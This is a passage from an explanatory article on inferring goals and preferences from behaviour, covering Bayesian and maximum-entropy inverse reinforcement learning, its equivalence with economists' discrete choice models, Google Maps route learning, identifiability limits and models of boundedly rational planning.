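Bayesian IRL calculates Q as if the actor may err now but will choose perfectly from the next step on. In the "soft" version, V is calculated to include the randomness in all the later choices too.

Bayesian and maximum-entropy IRL can predict different behaviour even in simple cases. Suppose a walker can turn left, onto a single path to the destination, or right, onto a path that soon splits in two, and all three routes are equally good. Bayesian IRL gives left and right 50% each, then divides the right-hand 50% between its two routes. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each route a third, so the walker goes left a third of the time. Rawat and Rust consider the Bayesian result a fault because it gives routes with fewer forks more probability for no good reason. But Bobu and colleagues' participants behaved more as Bayesian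 IRL predicts when the extra routes were near copies of each other, so the better model probably depends on whether people see the routes as different options.

To fit the weights, the program repeats a short loop. It works backwards from later states to earlier ones to calculate Q and V, then forwards to find which states the resulting policy visits and what feature totals to expect. Finally, it adjusts each weight:

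new weight = old weight + α × (demonstrated total − predicted total)

where α is a small step size. If drivers cover 1 km of unpaved road on an average trip and the model predicts 3 km, the weight on unpaved road goes down and the loop starts again. It stops when the totals match.

The original 2008 version of maximum entropy IRL wrongly favours risky actions that might turn out well when outcomes depend partly on luck. A later version, maximum causal entropy, measures only the randomness in the actor's choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation of IRL.

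### Solving the same problem again and again

All of these probabilistic methods search over reward functions and, for each one, calculate how someone with that reward function would act. The observer can't skip this calculation, because changing the reward in one place can change the best action far away. For example, a new toll on a bridge may change which way a driver turns when leaving home.

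According to Rawat and Rust, a single update of all the values in a general problem takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, and solving the problem takes many updates. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of quantities that describe a state. Six quantities with ten possible levels each make a million states.

Some newer methods reduce this computation. Guided cost learning, from 2016, runs the inner calculation for only a few rounds before each change to the reward, and uses a neural network in place of hand-picked features. The economists Hotz and Miller had found a different shortcut in 1993. They estimated the probability of each action directly from the data and used it to work out the long-run consequences of each action once, at the start. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, one can then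 search for the weights without solving the decision problem again.

### The equation the two fields share

Goal recognition is Bayesian IRL with a prior that allows only a short list of reward functions, each meaning "reach this goal". In the corridor, one such function gives a reward of −1 per step until the actor reaches the right-hand end, and another does the same for the left-hand end. If each has a prior of one half and all other reward functions have a prior of zero, an action's Q is minus its cost C from the earlier corridor calculation, and the formula for Bayesian IRL becomes that calculation, term for term. After two steps to the right, both give the right-hand end a probability of 98%.

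The reward function of an actor who wants something in the sixth cell has a prior probability of zero, so its posterior probability stays at zero whatever the actor does.

Researchers in both fields have claimed the same work. *Active Goal Recognition* (2019) lists Baker and colleagues' inverse planning as goal recognition in Markov decision processes, while *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) lists it as an application of IRL. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) makes the connection explicit by describing the candidate goals as a set of decision processes with the same transitions but different rewards.

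### Where the equivalence stops

Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method doesn't quite fit this scheme, because it applies the exponential to a choice between two whole plans, whereas a Boltzmann policy gives each step a probability and multiplies those probabilities.

In the corridor, the difference has little effect on the odds. Every plan that reaches the right-hand end includes the two observed steps, so the 2010 formula gives them a likelihood of 1 under that goal. Under the left-hand goal, they add four unnecessary moves, so their likelihood is 1 / (1 + e⁴), or about 0.018. The odds are therefore about 56 to 1 in favour of the right-hand goal, compared with 55 to 1 from the policy.

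The 2010 formula and a Boltzmann policy can give very different results in open space. In the earlier example, goal M is ten rows directly above the actor, and goals L and R are in the same row as M, five columns to either side. The actor can move in four directions, β is 1, and the three goals are equally probable at the start. After one step up, M has a probability of 47% under the 2010 formula and 45% under the Boltzmann policy. After four steps up, the policy gives M 77%, because an actor going to L or R could have turned sideways at any of those steps without lengthening the path, and this one never did. The 2010 formula still gives 47%, because its cost differences stay the same however many steps up the actor has taken.

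Most observers would grow more confident with each step, so the policy seems closer to ordinary judgement here. The 2010 method still works better when some observations are missing.

### The two compared

| | Goal recognition | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One run of actions, often unfinished or with gaps | Many demonstrations, usually complete |
| Hypotheses | A short list of goals | All reward functions of some general form |
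| Output | A goal, or a probability for each goal | A function that a planner can optimise, or a distribution over such functions |
| Timing | While the actor is still acting | Beforehand, from stored behaviour |
| Knowledge of the environment | What each action requires, changes and costs | The probability of each next state, or a large record of past transitions |

These are typical cases, and some systems combine the two approaches. Amado and colleagues built a goal recogniser that does most of its computation before it observes the actor. For each candidate goal, the program learns by trial and error how to reach it, with a reward of 100 for success and nothing otherwise. It doesn't need a written list of what the actions do. To recognise a goal, it only has to compare the actor's moves with the values it learned. Learning a policy for each goal takes longer than running a planner, but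 it only has to be done once.

They tested this on stacking blocks, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and moving around a grid, with four similar goals per problem. With a tenth of the actions visible, their best measure found the true goal in 80 to 90% of problems. The 2010 method included the true goal in its answer at least 90% of the time, but it often named several tied goals, so only 25 to 42% of the goals it named were correct. Each domain had only ten problems, and the same measure did much worse than the 2010 method at stacking blocks when the actor made some bad moves and half the actions were missing.

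Amado and colleagues think a goal recogniser doesn't need to recover the actor's rewards. That holds if people pursuing the same goal behave in much the same way, whatever their reasons. Elhadad and colleagues partly disagree, since one version of GRAIL uses IRL to learn how people approach each goal.

The list of hypotheses is the bigger restriction. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) observes that Bayesian methods for inferring goals typically consider only a finite set of goals or simple symbolic candidates. A list can include "make tea" and "make coffee", but it can't easily include a goal like "make tea unless it means washing a cup".

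IRL methods that learn from recorded transitions don't need a model of the environment, but Rawat and Rust point out that they still assume the actor's expectations are accurate. If a driver takes a busy road in the mistaken belief that it is clear, these methods will infer that the driver likes traffic. Wei and colleagues estimate the actor's beliefs along with the reward, and need a prior on how accurate those beliefs are, because a high reward and an over-optimistic forecast can produce the same choice. Both goal recognition and IRL usually assume that the actor ignores the observer, but cooperative IRL does not.

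### When a wall blocks the right-hand goal

Suppose the actor has taken two steps right and is in cell 6 when a wall appears in front of cell 7. A program that had only copied the actor's policy would predict another step right, into the wall.

The goal recogniser's output, "right-hand end, 98%", was a good answer before the wall went up. Now no action can reach the right-hand end, so the label gives no reason to predict one action over another. If the observer runs the recogniser again with the wall in place, the left-hand end is the only goal on the list that is still possible. The recogniser will therefore give it a probability of 100%, although the actor has been walking away from it the whole time.

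IRL can do better with the right data. Suppose coffee is at the right-hand end and tea is at the left, and the observer has watched the same person on many days, starting from different cells. From cell 3, the person goes for coffee, although tea is two steps closer. From cell 2, where tea is four steps closer, they go for tea. If each step has a reward of −1 and the person chooses consistently, the reward for coffee is between 2 and 4 higher than the reward for tea.

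One reward function that fits the earlier choices gives 10 for coffee and 7 for tea. Tea is five steps from cell 6, so going back for it leaves a net reward of 2, and the observer would predict that the person turns round. A reward function that gives 7 for coffee and 4 for tea fits those choices equally well, but going back for tea then leaves a net loss of 1, so the observer would predict that the person gives up. To tell the two reward functions apart, the observer needs data from days on which the person could have stayed put.

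A reward function can therefore represent a person's second choice and the point at which an option stops being worth the effort, which a goal label cannot. But IRL can only infer these from varied behaviour. If the person had always started in the middle and gone right, neither IRL nor the recogniser could have inferred whether they like tea.

Rawat and Rust describe a less tidy version of the same test in robotics. Programs learned to control a simulated four-legged "ant", and then the experimenters disabled two of its legs. A method that mainly imitated the demonstrations failed completely. Another method had learned a separate reward function, and retraining with that reward produced a new, crawling gait. This worked because the reward was for getting somewhere rather than for moving the legs in a particular way. IRL doesn't guarantee finding such a reward, since many other rewards fit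 the same behaviour.

### The same model in economics

Economists had been inferring preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. They start from a person who always chooses the best action, and explain the apparent randomness by things the observer can't see. The value of an action is Q(s, a) + ε(a), where ε is a private influence on that particular choice, such as a sore foot or a sudden craving. If the influences are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the extreme value distribution, the probability of each action is

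P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b) / σ)

where σ measures how large the private influences are. This is the softmax again, with σ in the place of 1/β, and Q is the soft version from maximum-entropy IRL. Rawat and Rust describe the two models as nearly identical under these assumptions. Rust helped to found the economic approach, so he has an interest in the comparison, but the equations do match.

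Bayesian IRL and an economist's model fit the corridor actor's steps equally well but interpret them differently, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to help. When an actor who wants the right-hand end steps left, as happens 12% of the time, Bayesian IRL treats the step as a mistake, while the economist's model treats it as the right choice for a reason nobody else can see. A helper using Bayesian IRL would therefore steer the person back, and one using the economist's model would leave them alone.

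Economists mostly want to predict what people would do under a policy nobody has tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data can't show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want, then simulated other tax rates. In their model, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher fuel tax left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. Such forecasts can sometimes be tested. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Todd and Wolpin, who fitted a model to data from only the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour.

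### Learning what drivers prefer

Google Maps is the largest published application of IRL. The user types in a destination, so the goal is already known. IRL infers how travellers weigh time against hills, road surfaces, safety and other factors. This is the reverse of the airport problem, where the observer knows how good each route is and has to infer the destination.

Barnes and colleagues trained their model on 110 million trips over a network of about 200 million states, most of them stretches of road. The largest version has 360 million parameters and took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor, with the work divided among many. An ordinary route finder can then use the learned reward for each stretch to look for the best path between any two points, whereas a learned policy would need separate instructions for every destination.

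Their algorithm also shows how closely the older ones are related. It uses the maximum-entropy calculation for the first H steps and assumes the traveller takes the best route after that. With no limit on H it is maximum-entropy IRL, with H = 1 it is Bayesian IRL, and with H = 0 it is a margin method. H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy, but it was only about a fifth of a percentage point more accurate than the next-best method.

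The main result is a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality, meaning a relative increase in how often the suggested route exactly matches the one the traveller took. The baseline is the fastest route after applying hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns.

| | Hand-tuned routes | IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, worldwide | 42.8% | 49.6% |
| Two-wheelers, nine test areas | 44.8% | 55.6% |

About half of drivers' routes still differ from the suggested route at some point. The 24% figure is for two-wheelers such as scooters, and the data for them covered only some regions, although the paper's summary describes the whole range as global.

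Much of the gain came from giving every stretch of road its own adjustable reward. In the nine test areas, a neural network that scored roads by general properties such as distance and surface raised exact matches for driving from 42.7% to 46.3%. Adding the individual rewards raised them to 50.3%. Some of those rewards correct the map and have little to do with drivers' preferences. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, gives the example of a road in Nottingham that the map marked as private because it had a gate. The gate is almost never closed and drivers went through it regularly, so the model gave that stretch a large positive reward.

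The trips also came from people using Google Maps for navigation. Many of these drivers were presumably following the suggested route, so their driving partly reflects the app's recommendations.

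## Can behaviour alone settle what a person wants?

Google could not have identified a single reward function from any number of recorded trips. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Reward functions usually aren't identifiable from behaviour, for two reasons. First, different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal, so behaviour would be ambiguous even if people never made mistakes. Second, people do make mistakes, so the observer has to assume something about how well they pursue what they want, and their behaviour can't confirm that assumption.

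### Different rewards, same walk

The corridor actor always steps right until reaching cell 7, and this behaviour fits even a reward of zero everywhere. Multiplying any reward that fits by a positive number gives another that fits. For example, if each step subtracts 1 from the total reward and arriving at cell 7 adds 5, walking there from the middle cell gives a total of 2. Doubling both amounts raises the total to 4, but the best route stays the same.

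*Potential-based shaping* is less obvious. It gives every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added terms cancel along any path, except at the two ends, much as the net height gained on a hill walk depends only on where the walk starts and finishes. In the corridor, let Φ be the cell number and set γ to 1, so there is no discounting. The original reward is −1 per step. After shaping, the reward is 0 for a step right and −2 for a step left. The total reward for going straight from the middle cell to cell 7 rises from −3 to 0, and the total for going one step left first rises from −5 to −2. The detour is still worse by 2, so an actor who makes Boltzmann mistakes with β = 1 still steps right 88% of the time.

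These two rewards describe quite different people. One finds all walking tiring and wants to get to the end. The other dislikes going left and has no particular interest in cell 7.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly which changes to a reward leave behaviour the same under the usual models. A perfectly rational actor reveals only which actions are best, so its behaviour can't reveal a change that keeps the same actions best. A Boltzmann actor reveals more, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much reward it loses. For example, a reward of zero would make the corridor actor step right only half the time, so the observed rate of 88% rules it out. An observer that knows β can also rule out rescaled rewards, but one that doesn't know β can't, because doubling the reward and halving β leaves the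 behaviour unchanged.

For a Boltzmann actor with known β, that leaves shaping and one other kind of change, which matters when luck affects the outcome. Suppose someone regularly takes a bus that is late one time in five. Their choice depends on the trip's average value, so we can't tell from it how that average is made up. The average is 8 if a punctual trip is worth 10 to them and a late one 0, but it is also 8 if a punctual trip is worth 15 and a late one −20.

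None of this does any harm while the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate show that if two rewards produce the same Boltzmann behaviour, they also rank every possible policy in the same order, so a machine could use either.

### When the environment changes

The bus company now cuts its service, and half the buses are late. The average trip is still worth 5 to the person who doesn't mind lateness, but only −2.5 to the person who hates it. If walking is worth 3 to both of them, the first should keep taking the bus and the second should walk. The observer could not have worked out which person was which from any amount of data from before the cuts.

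Rawat and Rust count this ambiguity among the basic problems that IRL shares with economics. Economists usually get a single answer by *normalising*, or fixing some quantities by convention. They typically set σ, the size of the private influences on a choice, to 1 and the reward for one reference action to zero in every state. If the reference action in the corridor is a step to the right, this convention leads them to infer that the person dislikes going left, even if the person actually finds walking tiring.

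That matters for some predictions but not others. If someone puts a toll on cell 5, which is more like a new tax, both rewards fall by the same amount there, so they still predict the same behaviour. If someone opens a door from cell 1 straight to cell 7, which is more like a new road, the two rewards predict different behaviour. From cell 2, the person who finds walking tiring goes left through the door, because that takes two steps instead of five, while the person who dislikes going left walks right. Shaping would have kept the predictions the same by attaching a reward of 5 to the move through the door, but nobody had ever made that move, so an observer who has only recorded "left costs 2" can't know about that reward.

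The scale of the rewards can matter when a toll is added. A toll of 3 would stop an actor who would gain 2 from the walk, but not one who would gain 4. The observer also can't compare how much two people care about something if it can identify each person's rewards only up to a multiple.

Two rewards that lead to the same behaviour can also lead to different behaviour if the actor's patience changes. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the actor gets 1 for every turn spent in cell 7. Give cell 7 a potential of 100 and every other cell a potential of 0. The shaped reward is then 90 for entering cell 7, −9 for each turn spent there and −99 for leaving. For this actor, entering from cell 6 and staying is worth 9 under either reward. An actor with γ = 0.95 gives more weight to the later losses, so under the shaped reward entering and staying is worth −81, and the actor would do better to keep out. Under the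 original reward, this more patient actor would still go straight in.

Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen however small the change in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. For every true reward, some other reward fits the same behaviour but ranks policies very differently after the change. A smaller change only requires a larger potential. A sensible prior would give little weight to the strange reward in the discounting example, which is positive for entering a room and then negative for staying, but hating a late bus is an ordinary preference.

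Watching the same person in several environments makes it easier to tell what they want. For example, one trip from cell 2 after the door opens would show whether the actor finds walking tiring or dislikes going left. Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues with showing in 2021 that combining environments reduces the ambiguity.

### When the planner is unknown too

So far the observer has known how the actor turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They use "planner" for whatever it is in a person that turns a reward function into a policy, with all its skill and all its biases. The observer sees only the policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward. An actor who always steps right could be any of these:

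| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the best action | Wants to reach cell 7 |
| Picks the worst action | Wants to stay away from cell 7 |
| Steps right whatever the reward is | Anything, including nothing |
| Picks whatever is most rewarding this instant | Gets 1 for each step right |

Every reward function fits any observed behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward.

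New environments do not help with this. If the door opens, an actor who picks the worst action and wants to avoid cell 7 will go through it just as readily as one who picks the best action and wants to reach that cell. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the person's policy perfectly, so further watching would add nothing. *Regret* is how much worse a policy does than the best one available. They show that whatever policy a machine adopts on the person's behalf, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that behaviour alone can't rule out.

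### Does simplicity help?

Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this approach helps here, measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward. The measure depends on the programming language, but in any ordinary language the odd explanations are short. Given a program that reproduces someone's behaviour, it takes only a few more lines to add that the person wants nothing, or wants to do exactly what they do. Two minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward, turn the sensible explanation into its opposite.

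They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the odd ones, because it has to record which actions are mistakes and how bad each mistake is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It is hard to identify the mistakes by asking people which of their own actions were irrational, because judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and someone's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

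This second argument is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann call its conclusion a conjecture. A sensible explanation contains more than the behaviour itself, but so does any program that generates the behaviour. If people have something like wants, the shortest program that reproduces what they do may well have to represent those wants. Simplicity would then favour the sensible explanation over "they want nothing".

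It still wouldn't favour the sensible explanation over its opposite. In physics, two theories that differ by a pair of cancelling minus signs make the same predictions, so either will do. But a machine built to help someone has to use the reward without the planner, so a minus sign in the reward is no longer cancelled. If the machine adopted the opposite explanation, it would work as hard as it could to keep the person away from cell 7.

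Armstrong and Mindermann also consider whether evolution could solve the problem, if apparent biases turn out to be good uses of limited thinking time in the environments where people evolved. They object that this would be extremely difficult to work out and assumes that people's goals roughly amount to reproductive success, which they clearly don't.

### Did Kasparov want to win?

Russell has questioned whether any of this matters in practice. In a 1997 match, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue. Russell thinks it would be ridiculous to conclude that Kasparov had been trying to lose that game and failed. Armstrong reports this objection and answers it in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*.

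Armstrong agrees that it would be ridiculous. But he has tried to lose at chess to his young daughter without making it too obvious, and has sometimes failed because she couldn't see the trick he had left open for her. Someone who saw only the moves might conclude that he was a weak player trying to win. The two cases differ in context, such as the $700,000 at stake in Kasparov's match. To use that context, an observer must already know that people care more about real dollars than about Monopoly money. Armstrong and Mindermann call such background beliefs about what people are likely to want, and what counts as acting sensibly, *normative assumptions*. They can't come from the behaviour alone.

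In Russell's example, the very weak assumption that people usually do better than the worst they could do is enough to rule out the explanation with two minus signs. Cases in which everyone agrees that the person is competent are harder. For example, Bayesian IRL and the economists' model both treat people as roughly rational, so that assumption can't settle their disagreement over whether the corridor actor's occasional steps to the left are mistakes.

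Armstrong suggests that language models could supply the missing assumptions, because they are trained on a huge amount of text in which people explain one another's motives. He told GPT-3, an early language model, that Kasparov had made a poor queen move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that Kasparov definitely did. When the opponent was Kasparov's young daughter, it answered that Kasparov probably cared more about encouraging her.

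The idea is plausible, but the test of it was weak. The second prompt stated that Kasparov was trying to encourage his daughter to play, so the model only had to repeat the motive. A reader who tried the same prompts found that a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback gave similar answers, while the original version's answers were creative but unhelpful. The model may therefore have learned some of the assumptions from human feedback, or at least needed that feedback to express them. Armstrong adds that a model's words have to refer to the right things in the world. A machine that writes well about human flourishing may still not use the term to mean what people mean by it.

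Even a perfect language model would not refute the impossibility result, which concerns inference from behaviour alone, because written explanations of motives are additional evidence. But it would make the result much less of an obstacle. Where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, the model would have to adopt one view or report the disagreement.

### Does a short list of goals avoid the problem?

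A goal recogniser with two candidate goals appears to avoid these ambiguities, because its candidates don't include an actor who dislikes going left. Skalse and Abate's analysis partly supports this. If every candidate reward function rewards only a single move, no two candidates can differ by shaping alone, so shaping no longer causes ambiguity.

Choosing from a list of candidate goals works only if the true reward is on the list. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) points out that someone who moves from A to B may like B or may dislike A. A list of destinations leaves out the second possibility. If someone leaves the left-hand end of the corridor to escape a cold draught, a recogniser using such a list will infer that they want to be at the right-hand end.

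The list also doesn't constrain the planner. If β is −1 instead of 1, the actor prefers worse actions, and two steps to the right give the *left-hand* end a probability of 98%. The recogniser doesn't consider this because its designers chose a positive β. They were surely right to, but that choice is a normative assumption too. With a short list, the designers therefore assume what the data can't establish. This is reasonable in an airport, where they know where the gates are and that passengers want to reach them, but much less so when the aim is to find out what someone values.

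Shehab and colleagues narrow the choice in a different way. They assume that the actor follows the maximum-entropy model, for which earlier work had found a formula that gives every reward consistent with a policy. Leaving out the subscripts for time, it is

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ × (expected ν of the next state)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ν(s) can be any number for each state. Each choice of ν gives a different reward function, whose long-run value is ν. If ν is zero everywhere, the reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability. In the corridor, this gives −0.13 for a step right and −2.13 for a step left, which describes an actor who likes doing what it usually does. This is close to the last row of the table, so the observer cannot rule out that odd explanation even when they know the planner.

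From these rewards, Shehab and colleagues choose either the one that changes least often over time or the one that needs the fewest features. Their algorithm for the first criterion provably finds the best answer with a practical amount of computation. It works backwards from the end of the behaviour, keeping each reward until it no longer fits and then starting a new one. In several small grid worlds, the rewards were easier to interpret than those from existing methods and transferred better to new settings. Simplicity is useful here because the planner is fixed in advance, so a reversed reward can't be offset by reversing the planner too. The method still depends on people's wants being simple in the way it assumes.

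### Small errors in the model of behaviour

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the observer's model of how people act and how they really act. Every model of human behaviour is wrong somewhere, so in practice it matters whether an observer with a nearly correct model will infer a nearly correct reward.

Skalse and Abate show that some errors in the observer's model of the person are harmless. If a Boltzmann observer is wrong only about the value of β, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. If the observer only needs to find the best policy, it can be wrong about much more, as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action in each state most often. It doesn't matter whether the person takes the best action 60% or 99% of the time, but the guarantee fails if a habit leads them to a wrong action more than half the time. An observer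 that assumes perfect rationality has no such tolerance for error.

Other errors can be serious even when tiny. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies identically. If the observer is slightly wrong about the person's discount factor, or about what the person's actions lead to, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward will be within 0.5 of the true one, which they consider a very large error. The reason is the same as in the example of cell 7, where a potential that cancelled exactly at γ = 0.9 no longer cancelled at 0.95. This is a problem because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and there is good evidence that people don't discount at a constant rate.

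Errors in measuring the behaviour can also lead to the wrong conclusion. If one option is better than another by only 0.02 and β is 1, the person picks the better option 50.5% of the time. An observer would need about 40,000 choices to be reasonably sure that the true rate wasn't 50%, and with fewer it could easily infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects every model in which a small change in reward produces a small change in behaviour, and that requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't remove it.

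If the person hardly cares, getting their preference backwards does them little harm. But the same 50.5% could come from someone for whom the difference is 2 and β is 0.01, a person who cares a hundred times as much and is very bad at choosing. That person's choices would look exactly the same, but getting their preference backwards would do them real harm.

Most of these theorems concern guarantees, so they show that large errors are possible but not how often they occur. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, which confirmed that a wrong model of behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward. The errors shrank when the model was closer to how the actors behaved.

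## What happens when people act inefficiently, by habit or by mistake?

Boltzmann rationality treats every mistake as a separate random slip, like a single wrong step in the corridor that the person then corrects. It doesn't suit someone who walks to the bus stop, realises they forgot their keys and goes home for them. In the corridor model, a wrong step has a probability of 12%, so ten in a row would happen less than once in a billion tries. But the person at the bus stop made only one mistake, failing to think ahead, and all the wasted steps followed from it. Habits don't fit the model either, because the person will probably do the same thing tomorrow.

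### An actor who wastes a key

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) studies failures of foresight in a maze game called Doors, Keys & Gems. The actor wants one of three gems. Some are behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. In one example, an actor with a single key walks past two more keys that it needs for the blue gem, uses its key on the first door in the way, and gets stuck. A person watching would probably say that it wanted the blue gem and hadn't planned ahead.

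A cost-based recogniser can't reach that conclusion. Once the key is gone, no plan reaches the blue gem, so the cost is infinite and the likelihood is zero. In this example every gem had become unreachable, so the recogniser gave each a probability of one third, including the red gem, which it had already ruled out. In a second example the yellow gem was still reachable, so the recogniser chose it.

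Bayesian IRL favoured the red gem throughout, for a different reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the actor a reward only for reaching the gem, with γ = 0.9 and, in these examples, β = 5. If a step in the right direction leaves a gem 2 steps away and a step in the wrong direction leaves it 4 away, the two options are worth 0.81 and 0.66, and the actor steps the right way 68% of the time. If the gem would be 20 or 22 steps away, discounting shrinks both values to about 0.1, and the actor steps the right way only 53% of the time. Bayesian IRL therefore infers that an actor walking towards both gems probably wants the nearer one.

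When an actor turned back for a second key, Bayesian IRL also wrongly rated the gem the actor was leaving behind as the more likely goal, because the Boltzmann noise model makes people quite likely to undo their last few steps by accident.

### Planning a little at a time

*Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS), the method that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues developed, puts the randomness in the actor's planning instead of its steps. The model actor first draws a random search budget, which is the number of situations it will consider before it moves. In the tests the budget averaged 38, and very small or very large budgets were rare. The actor then explores possible futures, usually starting with the ones that look most promising:

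P(explore s) ∝ exp(−f(s) / T)

Here f(s) is the distance travelled to reach state s plus a rough estimate of the distance left to the goal, and T sets how noisy the search is. T was 0.1, so a state that looked one step worse than another was about 22,000 times less likely to be explored next. Most of the variation between actors must therefore have come from the budget and from ties.

When the budget runs out, the actor takes the path to the last state it explored, even if that state is well short of the goal. It plans again only when it finishes this partial plan or something unexpected happens.

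The rough estimate of distance ignores doors, so the spot just beyond the first door looks very good to an actor who wants the blue gem. With a small search budget, the actor may stop searching before finding that there is another door and no key for it. This actor is therefore fairly likely to waste the key, while an actor who wants the red gem is unlikely to do so.

The observer runs this model forwards many times and keeps the runs that match what it sees:

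1. It creates a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a plan that is still empty. The accuracy tests used 10 hypotheses for each candidate goal.
2. When the actor moves, the observer extends any hypothesis whose plan has run out, by running the limited planner with a new random budget. Plans that already cover this step need no work.
3. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the new observation under that hypothesis. In the maze, a hypothesis that puts the actor one cell from its real position loses a factor of about 3,000 to one that gets the position right.
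4. It adds up the weights for each goal and scales the totals so that they sum to 1.

Suppose there are ten equally weighted hypotheses for each gem, and the actor turns towards the first blue door. If seven of the blue hypotheses and one of the yellow ones predicted that turn, the probability that the actor's goal is the blue gem is now about 88%.

After a while, a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight. The observer then drops low-weight hypotheses and copies high-weight ones, which risks discarding the true goal too early. To guard against this, it can bring back goals close to the actor's current position, or return to the step where a hypothesis went wrong and plan again from there. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues needed these repairs for badly inefficient and failed plans, but left them out of the accuracy tests because the repairs are slow and hard to tune.

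In the wasted-key example, SIPS's estimate settled on the blue gem as the actor's goal when the actor ignored the two spare keys and turned towards the first door, two steps before using its own key. The estimate did not change after that, because the method does not require the goal to still be achievable.

### Accuracy and speed in 2020

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with two versions of Bayesian IRL. The ordinary version had to work out the value of actions across the whole domain. The other had an unfair advantage because the researchers gave it, in advance, the states the actors would visit. The table shows the share of problems in which the true goal ranked first after the observer had seen half of the run, and the average computing time per step.

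| Domain | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 56%, 2.6 s | 42%, 0.2 s | 44%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems, 3 goals | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 60%, 7 s |
| Block Words, 5 goals | 84%, 4.2 s | 49%, 64 s | 80%, 2.1 s |
| Intrusion Detection, 20 goals | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing in two domains. In one of them, Intrusion Detection, an attacker targets up to ten servers. This domain has about 10³⁰ states, and 250,000 rounds of calculation covered only a tiny fraction of them. SIPS never needs a complete plan for every goal, so it avoids most of this calculation.

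The cost-based method is a stronger competitor to SIPS. On the inefficient runs, again at the halfway point, it ranked the true goal first in every problem in three of the four domains, and in 70% of the maze problems, compared with 75% for SIPS. Some of these first places were ties. In the taxi domain, which had three possible goals, it gave the true goal an average probability of only 35%. It was also slow, taking 330 seconds per step for Intrusion Detection, compared with 27 for SIPS. It would still have been a good choice when time was plentiful and actors couldn't get irreversibly stuck. Most of the test domains didn't allow irreversible failure, so these scores leave out the main thing that SIPS adds.

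The inefficient runs also came from the planning model that SIPS assumes. A fairer test used runs by five people. With three quarters of each run visible, SIPS ranked the right gem first 79% of the time and the right word first 73% of the time. Five people is a small sample, but the result suggests that SIPS doesn't depend on actors planning exactly according to its planning model.

### Misspelt words and dropped blocks

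People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with foresight. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) extended the model to three levels of error. At each step, the actor's goal has a small chance of changing to a similar but wrong one, which the actor may later correct. The actor may not plan far enough ahead, as before. It may also carry out a different action from the one it planned, such as dropping a block in the wrong place.

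In one example of a mistaken goal, an actor wants to spell "pear" with lettered blocks but stacks "paer". People watching recognised "pear" as the goal as soon as all four letters were in the tower. The Boltzmann model, which cannot represent a spelling mistake, rated "reap" more likely because fewer moves lead from "paer" to "reap" than to "pear".

In the maze, 18 people watched 16 runs and said which gem they thought the actor wanted. When an actor locked itself out by wasting a key, viewers recognised its goal as soon as it opened the first door, although they knew it would fail. The full model's probabilities correlated with people's answers at 0.87 in the maze and at 0.86 in the blocks task, which another 27 people watched. Alanqary and colleagues had tuned every model to fit these same answers, which inflates the correlations, but the full model still fit better than the others across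 most of the settings they tried.

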